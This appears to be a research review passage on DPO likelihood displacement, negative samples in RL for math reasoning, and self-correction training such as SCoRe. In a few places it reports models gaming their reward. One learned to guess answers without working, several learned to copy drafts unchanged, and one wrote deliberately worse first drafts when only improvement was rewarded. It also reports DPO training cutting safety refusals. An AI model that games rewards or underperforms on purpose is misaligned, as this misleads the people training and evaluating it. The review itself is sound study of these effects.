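A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs in a chat dataset by score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in the groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest groups.

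Razin and colleagues showed the practical danger in an experiment that used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model they were about to train, preferred refusals to compliant answers, and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

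Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusals. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The answers were sampled from the model itself, so using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent displacement.

A draft and a light revision of it resemble two refusals more than a refusal and a compliant answer. Suppose a revision changes the 50th token of a 200-token solution and repeats everything else. In a copy pair, the first 49 tokens contribute nothing to the DPO gradient because their terms cancel. At the 50th token, training raises the probability of the draft's token and lowers that of the revision's token in the same context. It then raises the probability of the remaining 150 tokens in the copy and lowers that of the same 150 tokens in the revision,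 where the context is almost identical. These increases and decreases need not balance, because the copy's tokens are easy to predict and are raised only weakly, while any token in the revision that has low probability is lowered strongly.

The CHES score supports the same conclusion. It is zero when the two sums of vectors are equal and usually negative for two unrelated answers of similar length. If a failed revision adds 20% more text, with vectors similar to those of the rest, the score rises to about $0.2\lVert S_w \rVert^2$. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response.

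Shared wording alone is a poor warning sign, however. Ranking pairs by edit distance instead did not predict displacement, and in most groups the chosen responses became more likely. A developer with pairs of drafts and revisions would have to compute the score itself, which takes one pass of the model over the data.

There is also some disagreement about whether one pair is enough to cause the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single training step on a single pair. As expected, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. Many chosen responses became less likely only when the team trained on a large batch of pairs with overlapping meanings. Razin and colleagues got displacement from one prompt, but they trained on it for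 many steps. Both results are compatible with small side effects that build up over repeated steps or many similar pairs. A model's corrections of its own work would supply plenty of similar pairs.

### Changing the loss

Three modifications of DPO are meant to keep the chosen response from losing probability. Each loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the expression shown, with $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ as defined earlier.

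| Method | Expression inside $\sigma$ |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l$ |
| DPO-Positive | $\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \lambda\max(0, -\beta\Delta_w)$ |
| DPO-Shift | $\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l$, with $f$ usually between 0 and 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | $\beta\Delta_w - \beta\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l} + 1 - \lambda)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 |

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its starting value. DPO-Shift gives the rejected response less weight. Bounded-DPO limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss.

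The next table applies each loss, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, to the two outcomes compared earlier for the 6-test draft and the 4-test rewrite. It shows each outcome as changes in log-probability. All four losses start at 0.69.

| Loss | Draft +2, rewrite −3 | Draft −1, rewrite −6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.49 | 0.50 |
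| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.71 |

With Bounded-DPO, the second outcome is worse than not training. Even if the rewrite's probability drops to zero, the logarithm in the expression cannot go below $\log(1-\lambda)$, which is −0.69 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. At that value, eliminating the rewrite raises the expression only as much as doubling the draft's probability. When training on a single pair, as long as the loss stays at or below its starting value, the expression is at least zero, so $\Delta_w \geq \log(1 - \lambda)$ and the chosen response keeps at least $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability.

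*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bounded-DPO and compared Bounded-DPO with the alternatives on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The instruction scores in the table come from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, and the mathematics scores come from GSM8K. The experiments used one run per setting.

| Method | Instructions, 0.5B model | Instructions, 7B model | Mathematics, 0.5B model |
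|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Cho, Oh and colleagues object that DPO-Positive, like DPO, can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero without making the chosen response more likely. In a toy problem with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but sometimes barely raised it, and responses outside the pair became more likely. The gains from Bounded-DPO are modest, and the smaller differences could be noise because the results come from single runs.

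The results for DPO-Shift are less consistent. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lower $f$ raises the probability of the chosen response, compared with DPO, if the gradients of the two responses overlap, as they did in 71% of the test pairs. However, this usually narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers to open-ended questions, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.44 with $f = 0.95$, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. DPO-Shift hardly helped in Mouiche and Bahi's runs, where chosen responses lost 10.6 instead of 11.9.

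Too much weight on the negatives can be far worse than too little. When Yang and colleagues gave the rejected response only 5% more weight than DPO does ($f = 1.05$), the model soon produced unreadable text.

Researchers tested all of these losses on first attempts. If the losses were applied to revisions, the effect of protecting the chosen response would depend on the pair. In a sibling pair, the protection favours a successful change. In a copy pair, a loss that reliably raises the chosen response's probability trains the model to copy more reliably, so a fix for displacement could make the problem worse if the model has stopped revising.

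### Does this mean that failures teach nothing useful?

One can reasonably argue for that answer when the failed revision differs only slightly from its draft. Only a few tokens in such a pair are informative, and the side effects on the shared text can outweigh their benefit. The failed revision may also contain a lot worth keeping, as when a rewrite has a sound new algorithm but one wrong index. *SLIME* (2026) warns that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them heavily can destroy valid syntax or reasoning.

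Displacement is also more likely to do harm where few responses are correct. A general question has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily end up on another, but most changes to a wrong proof leave it wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

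But models often improve while their chosen responses become less likely. Yang and colleagues measured displacement in Llama 3-8B, yet DPO raised its MT-Bench score from 5.64 to 6.51. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 in either direction, but in many responses the largest drop for a single token was about 10. A few such drops can make a whole response much less likely while most of its text remains about as probable as before. For revising, it would matter which tokens those are, because a model that loses the phrase with which it usually begins a correction may also make fewer corrections.

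The DPO-Shift scores also suggest that rejected responses carry useful information, because halving their weight lowered scores by about 0.4 points for Llama 3-8B and about 0.7 for Qwen 2-7B compared with DPO. Razin and colleagues' filtered refusal data support this too, since DPO worked as intended once the two responses in each pair differed enough.

"Nothing useful" also describes squeezing poorly because a squeezed model changes its behaviour, in a direction that depends more on its habits than on the content of the failure. If it mostly keeps its drafts, penalties on rare rewrites push it towards blanket caution. Researchers can test this prediction by varying the weight of negative samples in reinforcement learning. If it mostly rewrites, the probabilities in the three-action example are reversed: 0.60 for the ambitious fix, 0.30 for the small one and 0.10 for keeping the draft. The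 same penalty on a failed ambitious fix then changes them to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the small fix, and the model still revises 88% of its drafts.

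## Do negative examples preserve exploration or reduce it?

Penalizing a common response should spread out a model's probability, while penalizing a rare one should concentrate it. Several research teams have looked for such effects in reinforcement learning, some by training models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones. All of these teams studied first attempts, mostly at math problems, so their results are only indirect evidence about revision.

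In most of these experiments, a program compares each final answer with the known solution and rewards the model if they match. Exploration means that the model keeps trying different approaches, which may turn up new ones that work. Researchers often track it through entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When entropy is low, the model nearly always picks the same next token in a given context.

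### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each copy wrote eight answers to each problem and earned +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One copy learned only from its right answers, another only from its wrong ones, and others from both, using standard algorithms including GRPO.

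The researchers compared the copies by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure shows whether the model can still reach a solution at all. Because an estimate from only $k$ samples is noisy, they sampled $n = 256$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ right ones and averaged this quantity over the problems:

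$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 8 answers to a problem are right, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@4 is 0.79.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
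| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on only wrong answers, as negative examples, raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without lowering pass@256. Training on only right answers raised accuracy by a similar amount but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Entropy stayed near its original level with wrong answers and dropped quickly with right ones. The AIME figures are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points of pass@256.

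Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the softmax formula. The probability a penalized token loses goes mainly to the most likely alternatives, so penalties help if those alternatives are good. Penalties hardly change the probabilities of tokens the model is almost certain about, such as those required by grammar. The penalties for an error stop once the model no longer makes it.

A second experiment supports this account. Qwen3-4B solved 94.5% of the MATH problems with its "thinking" mode on, which lets it write out long reasoning before it answers. The researchers trained and tested it with this mode off. Penalizing wrong answers brought its score to 94.0%, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had, which a model that has never learned to repair its drafts may lack.

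Zhu and colleagues recommend the weighting in the last row of the table, which keeps right answers in training but gives them a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. They found that training on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps eventually made the model worse, but training on the weighted mixture did not.

### A less favourable result on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning, Qwen3-8B-Base was a general model with no training beyond pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model. They trained on both right and wrong answers using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

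| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess without working | No steady progress, and eventually garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

As in the earlier experiments, entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on right answers and stayed high when it trained only on wrong ones. Training on right answers also made the model's answers shorter, while training on wrong answers made them longer. But high entropy did not guarantee useful exploration, as the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base shows. Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in each answer had not appeared earlier in training. Training on wrong answers produced the most new sequences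 and training on right answers the fewest. They took this as evidence that negative samples promote discovery, although nonsense would also raise the count.

Tang and colleagues conclude that negative-only training succeeds only on certain models. It matched DAPO's pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues used. Stale samples may also have contributed to the difference between the two groups' results, because Tang and colleagues made four times as many updates on each batch of answers before sampling new ones.

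They then varied the weights of right and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying one or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the weights mattered far more than their absolute size. Extra weight on right answers sped up learning but reduced entropy, while too much weight on wrong ones made the model overly cautious and slow to learn. Validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

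The ratio of 0.5 seems far from Zhu and colleagues' 0.1, but the two numbers apply to different quantities. With rewards of +1 and −1, if a share $p$ of the answers is right, a weight of 0.1 gives right answers a total weight of $0.1p$, against $1-p$ for wrong ones. GRPO and DAPO rescale the rewards within each group, giving each right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Right and wrong answers then have equal total weight in every group, and a ratio of 0.5 halves the total for right answers. The two recommendations agree when $0.1p/(1-p) = 0.5$, or when the model gets about 83% of its answers right. At 50%, the weight of 0.1 gives wrong answers ten times the total weight of right ones, while the ratio of 0.5 gives them twice as much.

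### Which parts of a wrong answer to penalize

Tang and colleagues also changed the weight of individual tokens, choosing the 20% to which the model gave the highest or lowest probability.

| Tokens given more weight | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| Likely tokens in right answers | Falls faster |
| Unlikely tokens in right answers | Rises |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | Rises |
| Unlikely tokens in wrong answers | Falls |

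The last two rows match the three-action example. Negative examples preserve exploration when they penalize what the model usually does and reduce it when they penalize what it rarely does.

The researchers' own method, A3PO, starts by doubling the weight of unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong ones. It gradually removes the extra weight over the first 200 of 300 training steps. Its average score over five benchmarks was 40.4 against DAPO's 36.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 48.7 against 44.1 on Qwen3-8B-Base, and 63.4 against 60.1 on the DeepSeek model. All of these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run.

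In an ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO averaged 48.3 on three mathematics benchmarks. Adding either half of the method raised this to 50.8, and adding both raised it to 53.2. Keeping the extra weight on wrong answers throughout training gave only 51.8. The researchers attribute the lower score to a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Training on wrong answers widened that gap, and giving them more weight widened it further.

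*Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole answers. The method penalizes a wrong answer more if the model was more confident in it than in the others in its group, and rewards a right answer more if the model was less confident in it. It also penalizes individual tokens that the model is very certain of. With the full method, average accuracy was 47.3 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.2 for DAPO, and 56.7 on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.5. The token penalty worked best at a strength of 0.01. At 0.05 or more it did harm, because coherent reasoning needs many tokens that the model is rightly sure of.

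A wrong answer can also contain a lot of correct work. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model counting the odd primes below 30. The model first listed them correctly, but it omitted 29 from its final list and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including those in the correct first list.

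The researchers measured the damage by taking a fresh copy of the model for each question, sampling eight answers, making a single GRPO update and checking how the probability of the right answers had changed. For some questions it hardly rose, and for others it fell. The results were worst when the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Without the penalties for wrong answers, the probability of the right answers usually rose much more.

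In full training, however, dropping the penalties lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues raised it to 41.9 by reducing the penalty only on tokens whose internal vectors resembled those of right answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the same change raised the average from 33.9 to 36.3.

This advice can conflict with that of Tang and colleagues. The likely tokens in a wrong answer often belong to its correct steps, so one method may double a penalty that the other would remove. The conflict matters little for tokens with a probability near 1, because even a doubled penalty hardly changes that probability, but it does matter for tokens with a probability of perhaps 0.7.

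The problem gets worse when an episode has several turns. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained small Qwen models to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct one. GRPO penalized these good searches along with the mistakes that followed. In one run, the probability the model assigned to correct responses fell slowly while the reward was still rising, then dropped sharply after about step 120, and training collapsed.

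Their analysis predicts the most harm when wrong responses are improbable and resemble correct ones. Search results make the first condition more likely, because the model assigns lower probability to what it writes after text it did not produce. Self-correction has much the same structure. If the model writes a correct draft and then makes it wrong, a penalty on the whole episode also lowers the probability of the correct draft. Test results or a reviewer's comments in the prompt could make the revision less probable, as search results did here.

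### Failures from an older version of the model

An error that an older version of the model made may be one that the current version no longer makes. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when training continues on such samples without any correction for their age. Their method multiplies the log-probability of each sampled answer by its reward minus a baseline $V$. A low baseline puts the emphasis on successes and a high one on failures. In a simple softmax model, the logit of answer $y$ changes in proportion to

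$$\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - (\bar{r} - V)\,\pi(y),$$

where $\mu(y)$ is the probability of the answer under the old version that produced the samples, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the current model, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the old version's average reward.

The first term stays the same however far the current model has moved, so it keeps lowering the probability of failures even after the model has stopped producing them. When the baseline is below the average reward, the second term resists increases in an answer's probability, and this resistance grows as the answer becomes more probable. At $V = \bar{r}$ the resistance disappears, and the success that the old version sampled most often ends up with all the probability.

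Suppose the old version gave a wrong answer half the time, a right answer by method A 30% of the time and a right answer by method B 20% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.5. The formula of Arnal and colleagues for the final model then gives these results:

| Baseline | Wrong answer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (failures ignored) | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
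| 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The wrong answer disappears in every case, even when training ignores failures. The only added effect of emphasizing failures more is to remove method B, which was as correct as method A but less common. With fresh samples, by contrast, the choice of baseline makes no difference on average.

Arnal and colleagues found the same threshold when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and updated the copy of the model that generated answers only once every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the average reward collapsed. With rewards of +1 and −1, lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. Lowering it much further slowed learning.

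GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so its baseline is at the critical value. But GRPO usually limits how much one batch of samples can change a token's probability, so the collapse result does not carry over directly. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares GRPO with the lower-baseline method on stale samples. The lower baseline averaged 48.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored much higher on MATH-500 (79.2 against 70.2) but lower on three sets of contest problems, including AIME 2025 (14.2 against 18.5). Weakening the penalties may therefore hurt performance on hard problems, although the lower baseline scored higher on a set of olympiad problems.

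Many systems generate answers on some machines while updating the model on others, so the samples often come from a slightly older version of the model. *ASymPO* (2026) describes how this can unbalance training. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but each response's contribution to the loss also depends on its log-probability under the current model. As the model moves away from the version that wrote the responses, the positive and negative contributions can stop cancelling out.

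Lowering the baseline also trains the model to imitate everything the old version wrote, including its failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that lowering it by $\delta$ is the same as adding $\delta$ times the average log-probability of the old samples to the objective. If the old version mostly copied its drafts, this adjustment would train the new one to do the same.

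### Does a failed ambitious revision meet the conditions?

Negative examples worked best in these experiments when they came from the current model, penalized errors it made often, did not outweigh the successes by too much, and appeared alongside correct answers. A failed ambitious revision meets some of these conditions, and which ones it meets depends on the model and the pipeline.

A failed revision comes from the current model if the pipeline generates revisions during reinforcement learning, but usually not if it stores them as preference pairs. Even when the current model writes the revision, the draft in the prompt may come from an older version, so the model may practise correcting mistakes it no longer makes. First attempts don't have this problem because their prompts contain no earlier draft.

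Whether the error is common depends on what the model usually does. For a model that nearly always copies its drafts, the token results of Tang and colleagues and the squeezing effect both suggest that penalizing the unlikely tokens that begin a rewrite should reduce exploration.

Rare behaviour can also vanish without being penalized. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with 300 possible responses, in which two groups of responses were equally correct. Chance differences in sampling were enough for one group to displace the other. In 832 of 900 runs, a group became so rare that it appeared less than once per batch on average, and only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. If a model attempts an ambitious fix in one revision out of ten, and one attempt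 in ten works, a batch of eight revisions contains 0.08 successful ones on average, so the fix would start in the range from which the simulated groups rarely recovered.

A model's revisions usually include correct answers, but few of these fix a wrong draft. Before training, about eight in nine of Gemini 1.5 Flash's correct revisions started from a draft that was already correct, according to figures from Kumar and colleagues. Reinforcing all correct revisions equally would therefore mostly reward the model for not making correct drafts wrong.

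The size of the penalty depends on how the pipeline scores the group. A group of eight revisions might contain six copies of the earlier 6-test draft and two ambitious rewrites. With an all-or-nothing reward, if one rewrite passes every test, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven revisions gets −0.38. The advantages sum to +2.27 for the two rewrites and −2.27 for the six copies. If both rewrites fail, all the rewards are zero, and so are all the advantages. As long as the draft is wrong and the copies share its score, this kind of reward cannot discourage rewriting as a whole, although it does penalize a rewrite that fails when the other passes.

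It can when the reward is the share of tests passed. The next table uses the earlier example's assumption that each rewrite has a 40% chance of passing all 10 tests and otherwise passes 4.

| Outcome of the two rewrites | Probability | Combined advantage of the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 36% | −3.46 |
| One succeeds | 48% | +0.96 |
| Both succeed | 16% | +3.46 |

The average is −0.23, so training slightly discourages rewriting even though the rewrites pass more tests on average than the copies. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When both rewrites fail, the scores are close together, and dividing by their small spread makes a loss of two tests count as much as a gain of four. Without that division, the average would be +0.06.

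## Do models trained on their own corrections stop revising?

The standard version of this concern comes from a September 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who tried several ways of training a model on its own corrections. The model often learned to write a better first answer and then barely change it, which they called behaviour collapse. Unlike the exploration studies, this one measured revision directly, and some of its runs used no negative examples.

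### Fine-tuning on corrections that worked

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, tested on the same 500 MATH problems as before. It was asked to revise its draft without being told whether the draft was right.

The researchers first tried two kinds of fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. STaR, which ran for three rounds, sampled drafts and revisions from the model and kept only the cases where the revision repaired a wrong draft. Pair-SFT took a wrong and a right answer to the same problem and presented them as a draft and its revision, although the model had never made that revision. The researchers also tried each method with extra examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

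| Training | First-attempt accuracy | Second-attempt accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

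The four fine-tuned models were trained by imitation, which uses no rejected examples or negative rewards, so their training never penalized a failed revision. Even so, the models trained with STaR and Pair-SFT made smaller edits than the base model, and often made none. The Pair-SFT model trained with right-to-right examples changed no wrong answers to right ones, or right answers to wrong ones, in 500 problems.

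Revision can collapse without negative examples. If a developer adds them to a pipeline and the model starts revising less, the negatives may not be the cause. To find out, the developer would need a control run that discards the failed attempts instead of training on them.

Small edits can still do harm. The plain STaR model made smaller edits than the base model but broke more right drafts, 98 compared with 79. Changing one number near the end of a solution is enough to make it wrong. Right-to-right examples prevented most of this damage but also halved the repair rate, so the model partly learned to be cautious about revising any draft, right or wrong.

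At least for STaR, a likely reason that imitating successful corrections teaches a model to copy is that most of a typical correction repeats the draft. The tokens that fix the error are only a small part of what the model learns to predict.

Kumar and colleagues found a second problem, distribution shift. During Pair-SFT training, they tested the model on a fixed set of drafts from the original model and on drafts it had just written itself. It got better at correcting the old drafts and much worse at correcting its own. The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

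### Why reinforcement learning collapsed too

On-policy training removes the distribution shift because the model always practises on drafts it has just written. The researchers therefore tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, rewarding only a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon changed its answer much less often on the second attempt.

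This happens because the reward is 1 whether the model corrects a wrong draft or copies a right one. The model can therefore do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its drafts or by learning to answer well the first time and then leave the answer unchanged. Only learning to correct helps when the model gets a new problem wrong at first, but the reward doesn't favour it.

When Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its answers, it made them worse more often than better, so copying the draft was the quickest way to raise the reward. One-way preference pairs built from its revisions would also favour keeping the draft.

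Unlike the fine-tuning runs, this run is not a control for negative examples, because reinforcement learning makes below-average samples less likely. Failed revisions may therefore have contributed to the collapse, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of rewarding the model for copying correct drafts.

### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe splits the training in two. The first stage rewards only the second answer and holds the first answer close to that of the original model:

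$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_2 - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, and this KL term covers only the first answers. For mathematics, $\beta_2$ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty. Because the model cannot improve its first answers much, it has to increase its reward by revising them.

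The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the reward for the second, with $\alpha = 10$.

| Draft and revision | Reward for the draft | Reward for the revision, no bonus | Reward for the revision, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, still wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right, still right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |

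The bonus penalizes the model for damaging a right draft but not for failing to fix a wrong one. Copying a wrong draft and trying but failing to repair it both score 0, so a model that correctly identifies its draft as wrong risks no penalty by attempting an ambitious repair.

The bonus changes less than it seems to. The revision's reward is

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1 + \alpha)\,r_2 - \alpha\,r_1,$$

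and by the time the model revises, $r_1$ is fixed. For any given draft, a right revision earns 11 more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. Averaged over many samples, the bonus therefore acts like an elevenfold weight on the second answer, which makes it count for more against the first answer and the KL penalty. It does not shift the balance between revising and copying. A model that damages more drafts than it repairs, and cannot tell which are which, still earns most by copying all of them.

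Which answer gets the bonus also matters. Kumar and colleagues trained each answer only on its own reward, so a bad draft earned nothing from the improvement that followed. When they also counted later rewards towards the draft, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a smaller bonus ($\alpha = 1$), the model again learned to copy its draft.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
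|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Each part helps a little, but the bonus accounts for only 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 problems. The ablation does not include repair or damage rates, so it is unclear whether those nine problems come from more repairs or less damage.

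In mathematics, the clearest thing the model learned from the full SCoRe method was to leave correct answers alone while still fixing wrong ones. It changed 7 correct drafts to wrong answers, compared with 79 for the base model. It fixed 29 wrong drafts, compared with 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain between attempts improved by 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from spoiling fewer correct drafts.

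On code, by contrast, most of the improvement came from extra repairs. Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe repaired 15.2% of HumanEval problems, up from 7.9%, while its damage rate fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. Some of the trained model's corrections changed a single step, and others rewrote the whole solution.

### Small models that copied from the start

Cho and colleagues studied this question in May 2025 with code models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Before any correction training, 93% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong second answers were near-copies of its first, so training did not cause this apparent collapse. The model already rarely revised its code when given a plain request to correct it, with a repair rate of 1.4% and a damage rate of 0.6%.

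SCoRe's first stage failed on this model. The KL penalty on the first answer grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. Cho and colleagues suspected that the copying was responsible. If the second answer nearly repeats the first, rewarding changes to the second conflicts with holding the first in place. To check, they fine-tuned a version of the model on mixed answers from Qwen and Gemini so that its second answer would differ from its first. That version completed the first stage without breaking down, even with a $\beta_2$ of 0.25.

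Their own reward adds half of the draft's score to the improvement between attempts. When they raised that weight to 1, the reward depended only on the second answer, and the two answers became tightly coupled, as in the Gemini experiment. When they lowered it to 0, only the improvement counted, and the model learned to write worse drafts. The table compares the half-weight version with three other methods on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

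| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of one- and two-answer examples | 44.2% | 44.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| ReVISE, imitation with a learned signal to revise or stop | 34.6% | 41.2% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the second answer only | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the half-weight reward | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

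So a small model that hardly ever revises can learn to revise. ReVISE repaired as many drafts as the best reinforcement learning run but damaged more, so imitation does not always teach a model to copy its draft either. But its gains did not carry over well to new datasets. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B trained with ReVISE fell from 23.8% to 19.0% between attempts.

### A test with charts

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of when copying appears and disappears. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images, to write code that reproduces a chart. Before revising, the model receives the chart its first program drew, or the error message if the program crashed, which is evidence that Gemini lacked. The researchers counted how often the second program repeated the first, and measured how much the score changed on charts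 that both programs could draw.

| After this stage | Repeated programs | Average change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.9% | −0.36 |
| Fine-tuning on single programs | 81.5% | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 2.3% | −0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.2% | +0.30 |

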